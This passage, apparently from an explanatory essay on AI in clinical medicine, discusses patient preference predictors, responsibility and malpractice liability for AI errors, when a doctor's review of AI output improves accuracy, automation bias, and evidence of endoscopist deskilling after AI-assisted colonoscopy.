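Shalowitz and colleagues found that a very crude statistical rule predicted patients' wishes about as well as surrogates did. The rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It used no information about the individual patient. In the situations where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these situations were easier.

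*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their background, their attitudes and the treatments they would want. When a patient lost the ability to decide, a "patient preference predictor" would estimate the patient's wishes from the answers of similar people.

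*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic facts, another from facts likely to be in a medical record, and a third that added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's own partners, but the highest accuracy was 70.6%, which means errors for roughly three people in ten. Although this is a small improvement on surrogates, it is a poor basis for letting anyone die without further discussion.

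Critics' deeper objection is that a prediction based on other people doesn't respect the patient even when it is correct, because it ignores his own reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version to answer this. Developers would further train an LLM on material by or about one person, such as emails, past treatment decisions and answers to questions about care. It could then estimate what that person would choose, how strongly he would feel about it, and how much he would want his family involved. For the young woman in a vegetative state, it might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue even if most women like her would not.

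Nobody has yet tested a full version. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the proposal's supporters reply to its critics, including Starke and Jox, who had doubted that LLMs were consistent enough to do this. Earp and colleagues note that Starke and Jox went on to develop the Swiss predictor. They also cite a study in which an LLM given interviews with people predicted their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. But the study didn't test decisions about dying, and a person's emails may contain very little evidence of whether they would want a ventilator.

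No test of such a predictor is perfect, because the patient whose wishes matter can't confirm them. Earp and colleagues suggest testing it on people who can still speak, and comparing it with surrogates on the same questions. This seems a fair test, though it measures what people say about an imagined future. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Such changes limit how accurately relatives and written instructions, as well as software, can reflect a patient's wishes.

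Training a model on medical records could make its predictions of patients' wishes worse. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would learn what hospitals did, which is often not what patients wanted. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model might treat that mistrust as a settled wish for resuscitation and attribute that wish to a patient who doesn't have it.

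In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for others supported using a tool to predict what a patient would choose, but they wanted surrogates to decide how to use it. Some worried that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The other five said they would ignore the prediction because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

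One of the better uses of the software may come before the patient falls ill. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that it could draft a person's advance instructions for him to correct and approve. He would then make the decision himself, without having to write the instructions from scratch. If a patient has left nothing in writing, a prediction could still help a divided family, as long as somebody who knew the patient could challenge it.

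### Is anyone responsible when a machine is wrong?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody who is properly responsible for some harms caused by machines that learn from data. We normally blame people only for things they could foresee and control. Such a machine may behave in ways its makers couldn't predict and its users can't control, so it seems unfair to blame either, and blaming the machine would be pointless.

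People can be responsible for choosing to run a known risk as well as for a particular mistake, which weakens this argument. A hospital that installs a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% knows that the alert will miss about one in five patients with sepsis, even though it can't know which ones. If the hospital let the alert replace nurses' checks, it couldn't reasonably claim that those misses were unforeseeable. Developers are also responsible for how they tested the software and what they claimed about it, and clinicians are responsible for relying on it when they had good reason to doubt it.

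When AI software contributes to a patient's injury, several parties may be responsible. The developer can blame the hospital for using the software on unsuitable patients, the hospital can blame the clinician for accepting a bad recommendation, and the clinician can blame the developer. A contract that specifies in advance who must investigate and pay would fix much of this. It wouldn't settle who was morally at fault, but an injured patient may care more about getting an answer.

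Parsons and Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, think the clinician must answer for the decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that managing a patient has no single correct answer because it means choosing which risks that patient should accept. Like Topol, they point out that guidelines don't fit every patient. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from them, and someone has to answer for doing so.

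They describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". They say a doctor who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

Having something to lose plausibly makes people more careful, but it can also make them careful about the wrong thing. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan that protects her and does nothing for the patient. She may also avoid a risky operation that the patient would accept. An emergency physician may never see her patient again, yet few people conclude that she can't treat him responsibly. Parsons and Rodman's argument would be stronger with evidence that patients do better when the person deciding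 has a personal stake.

They also write that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it herself. A doctor who approves an AI system's plans after glancing at each for a few seconds wouldn't meet this condition, even though her name would be on every one. The condition alone rules out many arrangements in which a human only signs off. Whether doctors who supervise AI catch its errors is a separate question.

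### A person who decides, or a party who pays and corrects?

Accountability for a serious mistake means that somebody should explain to the patient what happened, compensate him, and prevent it from happening again. A company or hospital can do all three even if no physician made the original decision. It can probably pay more than an individual doctor could, and it may be better at preventing a repeat, since fixing a program can protect every later patient rather than only one doctor's patients. A person should give the explanation, but that person needn't have chosen the treatment.

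Someone who pays for harm afterwards can't change the decision in time to prevent it. The man who fears bleeding needs to be able to tell someone with the authority to act that the standard advice doesn't suit him. Having such a person may rarely matter if he can state his preference clearly and the software responds to it, but it matters much more when a patient is confused, a family is divided, or the treatment can't be undone. The case for a responsible person is strong in those decisions, but it doesn't require a physician to make every routine one.

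Compensation from a software company also wouldn't satisfy every grieving family, because some may want a particular person to admit that she got it wrong. But families already often go without that admission, because harm can come from a badly run ward where no single person made a terrible choice.

### What the professional bodies want

Under the AMA's August 2026 framework, physicians should remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. The AMA accepts that individual tasks will change and that other staff, patients or technology can take over some of the work, but it gives physicians a central role in defining which responsibilities they keep. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that physicians have to be "in the loop" and doubts that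 anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, also argues in *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) that AI should complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them.

Both organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake. The AMA headed its framework "An Enduring Scope of Practice", and scope-of-practice rules reserve certain work for certain professions. *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era*, the Digital Medicine Society's agenda for a working session, listed setting out physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" as its first objective, so the session began by assuming that they had some.

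Advocates of autonomous AI have interests too. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that Emanuel's co-authors on the case for autonomous AI include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs a health technology company. Rodman has done work for Google that was unrelated to the commentary, and if anything this tie makes his defence of physicians slightly more persuasive.

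These interests are a reason to ask for evidence that physicians are better than other people, or than software, at acting on patients' values, and the AMA's framework offers none. The studies of surrogates suggest that physicians aren't naturally good at guessing those values. The AMA would have a better case if it could show that physicians who ask patients about their goals choose treatments the patients are later glad they had.

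### Who pays when the advice was wrong?

In the United States, a patient suing a physician for malpractice generally has to show that the physician's care fell below the professional standard, roughly what a competent physician would have done in the same situation, and that this injured the patient. A bad outcome isn't enough, so if the man with the irregular heartbeat understands the risks, refuses the drug and then has a stroke, his doctor may have done nothing wrong.

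If a physician follows wrong advice from an AI system, their liability depends mainly on whether a competent colleague would have noticed the problem. Following the software's recommendation is unlikely to be a complete defence, especially if the recommended dose was clearly unreasonable. The patient might also sue the hospital for using the software badly or the manufacturer for selling a defective product.

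If a physician rejects correct advice from an AI tool, she can argue that her own choice was still within the normal standard of care. But the software may have recorded the warning, and the patient's lawyer can show that record to a jury. The standard could also change as more physicians use AI. Rejecting an accurate tool's advice might look prudent while few hospitals have the tool, but negligent once most do.

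If no physician was involved, there is no physician's decision to judge, so a claim would more naturally be made against whoever offered the service or made the software. But Owens reports that questions about who would be liable for autonomous AI's errors are still largely unaddressed, even as Utah moves ahead with the technology.

Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how jurors might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the physician less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care. In a 2025 experiment on missed abnormalities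 in scans, Bernstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had spotted the abnormality the radiologist missed than if both had missed it. Participants in both studies read short summaries and didn't hear witnesses or argue with other jurors, so real verdicts could differ.

These results suggest that AI can make a physician's legal position worse even when she uses her own judgement sensibly. An article in Medical Economics describes a "no-win" situation in which physicians must rely on tools they may not fully understand and still take all the blame. The experts in the article want hospitals to share the burden by providing training, feedback and support. It would also be fair for hospitals and developers to share the cost of mistakes, since hospitals choose the software, developers build it, and physicians often do neither.

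Actual disputes can be harder to resolve than those in the experiments. In the lawsuits over TruDi, a guidance system for sinus surgery, a court may need to know what the screen showed, what the surgeon could see for herself and whether an older version of the system would have done better. A patient who can't get records of this evidence will struggle to prove a case against anyone.

The threat of a lawsuit could also change the advice patients get. If juries punish physicians for rejecting AI recommendations, a physician might pressure a man to take the stroke drug even though he has good reasons to refuse it. She would be safer if the record showed the risks she explained and how he weighed them.

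## Does a doctor checking the AI make care safer?

A doctor who reviews an AI system's answers can fix its mistakes, but she can also overrule its right answers and make care less accurate. Hospitals that worry about the system's mistakes usually plan for a physician to review its answers, which also reassures patients who want somebody to answer for the decision.

### When a check pays off

Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A doctor reviews every answer, correcting a share d of the wrong ones and wrongly overriding a share f of the right ones. Together they are right this often:

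team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first part counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she fixes. Without her, accuracy would be a. Her review therefore helps only if she fixes more answers than she spoils:

(1 − a)d > af

Suppose a doctor checking an AI overrides 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it makes 30 errors in every 100 answers and she adds 3.5, so she improves accuracy if she corrects more than about 12% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it makes only 5 errors and she adds 4.75, so she would need to correct more than 95% of the AI's errors to improve accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, she would lower accuracy even if she corrected every error it made.

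The shares d and f also tend to move together. A doctor who trusts the system more will overrule fewer of its right answers but also catch fewer of its wrong ones. To improve on both, she needs a better sense of when the system is likely to be wrong.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, although some do far more harm than others. If a system is right for 95% of 1,000 patients, and a doctor corrects 40% of its errors but overrides 5% of its right answers, she fixes 20 wrong answers and changes about 48 right ones to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%. Her patients would still be better off if the mistakes she fixed were, on average, at least two and a half times as harmful as the ones she made. That could easily be true if most of her corrections kept people with heart attacks in hospital and most of her mistakes only led to unnecessary tests.

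The formula also applies only if she reviews every case. Suppose the system marks 100 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them. If she reviews only those 100, at the same rates as before, she fixes 12 answers and spoils 3 or 4. Accuracy then rises to nearly 96%. She now makes the system safer because it is right only 70% of the time in the cases she sees. The gain might be smaller in practice, since cases that are hard for the software may be hard for her too.

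Some systems decline to answer when they are unsure, and the formula has no term for this. If a system answers 80 of every 100 cases and gets 95% of those right, it handles 76 cases correctly. The outcomes of the other 20 depend on a doctor who decides without an AI answer to check.

### Teams in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

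That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

In one experiment, people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate at two tasks. They scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, so they introduced more errors into its answers than they corrected. They scored 81% alone at classifying birds and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, fewer people will be able to check AI well as it improves.

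These experiments don't cover every kind of teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher is also slightly unfair to the team, because the higher score may include some luck.

The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may have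 gone unnoticed.

A review of 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to hospitals. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely get the full benefit of both partners. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that the average gain over clinicians alone was seven percentage points and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. Medical Economics quotes the review's conclusion that teams "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better partner. This doesn't show that clinicians make the AI worse, because a team that tied with the AI would also fit the description.

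### Physicians with a language model

In the first well-known randomised trial of an LLM as a diagnostic aid, access to the LLM did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases based on real patients. All had their usual resources, and some could also use the LLM. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the model, GPT-4, did well on its own.

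GPT-4 helped physicians more in a later randomised trial, whose management vignettes Brodeur and colleagues reused to test o1-preview. But it raised the physicians' scores only to about the level GPT-4 reached alone, so adding a physician did not noticeably improve on the model's answers.

One explanation is that the physicians didn't know how to use the tool. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI. Training might therefore help. The paper on the diagnostic copilot cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when physicians learn about AI first, or when the software is part of a workflow designed for collaboration. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested such workflows in a randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*.

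Having people work with AI may also save time. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomised study in which people and AI together screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as staff who read the charts by hand, and in much less time.

In their meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits from collaboration, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. A reported benefit may also mean only that clinicians did better with AI than without it, without showing whether they did better than the AI alone.

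### Trusting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its lack of output, despite evidence that it is wrong. It lowers d in the formula because the doctor accepts errors she could have caught.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

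| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the formula to these figures. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists improved accuracy by checking the AI, and only slightly. The inexperienced ones lost accuracy both by accepting wrong suggestions and by rejecting right ones. But no hospital would knowingly buy software that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice more than how they would perform with a real product.

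Wrong AI advice can also make clinicians less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline. Correct recommendations made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably meaning ten times the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). The same article reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often, and that people defer to the machine more when its answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for hospitals that hope to have cheaper, less experienced staff supervise the AI, because those staff would be weakest on the cases that most need a second opinion.

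### Rejecting a right answer

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, leads a doctor to reject advice that is better than her own judgement, which raises f. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted correct advice from an AI.

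Penda's clinical officers in Nairobi may have done the same when they ignored valid warnings from AI Consult. Staff can also ignore good advice because they are too busy to act on it, so this isn't clear proof of aversion. Still, it fits what Meehl and his successors found when clinicians were free to overrule a formula.

The two biases make it hard to give doctors useful general advice. If a hospital warns its doctors not to trust the software, they may catch more of its errors but will probably also override more of its right answers. If the hospital tells them the software is excellent, they will probably override fewer right answers but miss more errors.

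Doctors may need to learn from experience which AI answers to doubt. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and attributes the disappointing results to too little attention to human learning in the experiments. This is plausible, because someone who never finds out which answers were right is unlikely to learn when to overrule the AI. Emergency physicians often lack this feedback too, and hospitals could start improving their checking by providing it.

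### When the doctor misleads the machine

A check is most useful when the doctor and the machine make different mistakes. Their mistakes are less likely to differ if the machine gets its information from the doctor. Suppose a physician decides that a man's chest pain is muscular. She describes it that way to an LLM, leaves out the weak pulse in one arm, and asks for advice on painkillers. The reply may repeat her mistake with more detail and confidence, and she may take it as independent confirmation.

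LLMs seem easy to mislead in this way. In a 2025 experiment in *Communications Medicine*, researchers planted a single false detail in clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers. In another experiment, ChatGPT Health changed its advice about urgency more often when a friend had played down the symptoms. Neither experiment tested doctors treating patients, but a doctor is unlikely to catch an error she introduced herself.

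A system could avoid some of this by reading the original test results or questioning the patient before it receives the doctor's opinion. Its answer would then be a genuine second opinion, though it would still depend on whoever examined the patient and wrote down the findings.

### The argument that oversight makes good AI worse

In *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that human oversight of this kind will eventually make care worse. Their article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that AI already rivals or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks, and that the gap will grow as models improve and physicians lose skill. It also claims that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, it does better alone than with a person correcting it. Owens quotes the forecast that superior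 autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Medical Economics lists much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a trial with real patients who had type 2 diabetes, those who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The article bases its claim that people make the AI perform worse on the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies.

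It also draws on chess, where by 2017 programs alone had surpassed the best teams of people and programs. But a chess program has complete information about the board, and the result of the game shows who played better. The software advising on a man with chest pain may have no record of his weak pulse, and if he goes home, no one may find out whether the advice was right.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The formula supports him there, because even a doctor who caught every error would have to override fewer than about one in 1,000 of its right answers to improve on it. But the systems described so far are much less accurate. MIRA, for example, was right in 87.8% of the cases it shared with physicians. A doctor who overrode 5% of its right answers would still improve on it if they corrected more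 than 36% of its errors. Nobody has shown whether doctors would manage this.

Two of the four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, would benefit financially if regulators and hospitals accepted autonomous AI. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company where Neal is chief executive. Southwick reports that Neal described Curai's founding mission as proving that AI could outperform people at medicine's core cognitive work. These interests are a good reason to look carefully at how the article uses its evidence, though they don't make the meta-analyses wrong.

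### Wachter's reply

Robert Wachter, whose book the article set out to rebut, accepts some of its argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. He also expects AI to learn to handle messy real cases eventually. He favors physicians aided by AI because of the other things physicians do, and because he believes patients will continue to value them.

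TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes a comparison between physicians and doormen. People expected automatic doors to make doormen redundant, but doormen also collect parcels and listen to complaints, and luxury buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause any deaths. They cite estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs unsuitable for their age.

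Those figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not that an AI system would make fewer mistakes with the same patients. Wachter's comparison also has a weakness, because if physicians are valuable mainly for explaining a grim prognosis or guiding a hard choice, they could do both without the power to overrule the AI's diagnosis.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Wachter cites the Oxford trial, in which members of the public using LLMs did much worse than the LLMs did alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. In their example, the scenario mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant told the AI only that it was a bad headache. They think a patient with that headache would have said how bad it was.

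This is a fair criticism of the trial, but real patients may still leave out something important. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a good system will ask about it. In a test of 159 simulated consultations, specialists judged Google's AMIE better than physicians at drawing out the patient's complaint (97% favourable ratings against 50%) and at asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body (88% against 35%). But the patients were actors who had learned a case, so the test doesn't show how AMIE would do with a confused or frightened patient.

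Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned each patient and recommended treatment, and the physician who then saw the patient could look at those recommendations. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better than the physicians' own. The study comes closer to testing oversight than any simulation does, but the results may partly reflect physicians who never looked at the recommendations.

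Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. Even so, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The physicians who judged the recommendations also knew the source of each one. The study therefore supports handing some simple online visits to AI, but it provides little evidence about using AI in a chest-pain clinic.

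### Do the premises hold?

Southwick reports that Topol objected on social media that the claim of AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that too few studies have been done there, and blames the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment, which makes them hard to run. According to Medical Economics, the article itself cites a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI, including one on an intermittent irregular heartbeat and others on cases with unusual features.

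In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says he thinks many of the studies measure the wrong thing. He recalls that hospitals spent decades improving measurable parts of care, such as how often staff followed guidelines, and often found that patients were no healthier. He sees the same risk in scoring AI on diagnoses and test choices. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where improvement was clearer in the notes than in patients' health.

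His general point is right, but the Kenyan trial is odd evidence to use against autonomous AI. It compared clinicians with AI to clinicians without it, so its weak result counts at least as much against physicians using AI as an aid.

The claim that AI is already better therefore holds reasonably well for diagnosis from written records but remains unproven for whole episodes of care. The claim that people worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them holds on average across laboratory tasks, but the effect depends on how many errors the doctor catches, how often she interferes and how serious the mistakes are. The clinical review found that teams did not beat the AI, but it did not find that they made its results worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from one arrangement, in which a person sees every case and can freely overrule the machine, so a hospital where this fails can still try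 other arrangements before removing the doctor.

### Judging first or seeing everything at once

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis unaided, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. In one of them, 274 medical professionals judged endoscopy cases with help from a simulated AI.

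Yet Liu and colleagues found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. A doctor who has already made a judgement may be reluctant to change it, which would raise f. If the AI is more accurate than she is, this reluctance could outweigh the benefit of her independent judgement. But the studies differed in their tasks, software and clinicians, so the order may not have caused all of the difference in gains. Judging first also keeps the doctor practising the skill she needs to catch errors, a benefit these studies don't measure.

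### Showing uncertainty

Another idea is to show the doctor how confident the software is, or why it reached its answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither significantly changed how well teams did. The 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when generative AI gave explanations, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, which isn't surprising, since an LLM can write a persuasive explanation for almost any diagnosis.

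Confidence ratings are useless if they are always high, as they were when 15 chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies. If they are reliable, they are better used to decide which cases a doctor reviews. In the half of admissions where Bao and colleagues' agent was most confident, a doctor would have very few errors to correct and many right answers she might wrongly change, so she would be more useful reviewing the other half.

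### Reviewing only some cases

Hospitals could also send a doctor only the cases in which two independent opinions disagree. For instance, two different AI systems might read each scan, and a radiologist would decide when their readings differed. She would then spend her time on cases where at least one reading must be wrong. But she would not see cases where both systems made the same mistake, and systems trained on similar data may share many mistakes. This approach also saves doctors less time if one of the two opinions comes from a doctor.

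The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, their teams outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, but they caution that the division of labour may not be the reason, because the experiments differed in other ways.

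Selective review still seems promising because doctors would spend their time on the cases where they are most likely to help. Hospitals would need to compare it with full review on the same patients, and count serious errors separately from trivial ones.

### Auditing afterwards

A doctor can also review a sample of cases after the system has acted. By then she can't overrule a correct decision by mistake, but she also can't stop a wrong one from reaching the patient. This kind of audit therefore suits reversible decisions that do little immediate harm, such as a small change to blood pressure medication. It is a poor safeguard for deciding whether a man with chest pain can go home.

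An audit can reveal patterns that a doctor checking one patient at a time would miss, such as a run of errors in patients who have had their gallbladders removed. The developer can then fix the problem for all future patients. But the sample has to be large enough. If a system makes a serious error in 1% of cases, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen records has about a 37% chance of seeing no serious errors. With 300 records, the chance falls to about 5%.

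The auditors should also form their own opinion before seeing the system's decision, or automation bias may affect them too. The argument against judging first is much weaker for auditors, because one who clings to a mistaken view only causes a false alarm that her colleagues can look into.

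## Do clinicians lose skill when AI does the work?

A doctor can catch an AI system's mistakes only if she can still do the work herself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Deskilling is losing a clinical ability by relying on a machine. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the ability, for instance because a trainee has always had software to read the scans. Mis-skilling is learning the machine's errors. If a program for finding growths in the bowel tends to overlook flat ones, a trainee who learns to recognise growths from its markings may also overlook flat ones, even when the program is off. Most of the clinical evidence concerns deskilling and comes from a single procedure, colonoscopy.

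### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking mainly for adenomas, growths in the bowel's lining. Most adenomas never become cancer, but some do, and removing them prevents it. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. When this rate is higher, fewer patients later develop bowel cancer or die of it. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist looks.

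AI programs for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists performed without this help once they were used to it. Four Polish centres had introduced the software in late 2021 for a randomised trial in cancer screening. The equipment automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the examination date determined whether a patient had AI. The study used the records of patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening, to whom the same switching applied.

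The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience, counted from medical school. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, while staff got used to it. Endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and between endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

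Endoscopists did not find fewer of the more dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see. So the endoscopists were probably missing smaller growths, and the harm from that is less certain.

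### Did AI cause the drop?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests the extra work could have left doctors tired or hurried. But their total workload may have risen by much less, since they had stopped doing screening examinations.

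The suspension may have mattered more by changing which patients came, since those from the waiting list might have had fewer adenomas. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the groups probably remain. She adds that the paper doesn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, or make clear whether date alone determined which later patients were examined without AI.

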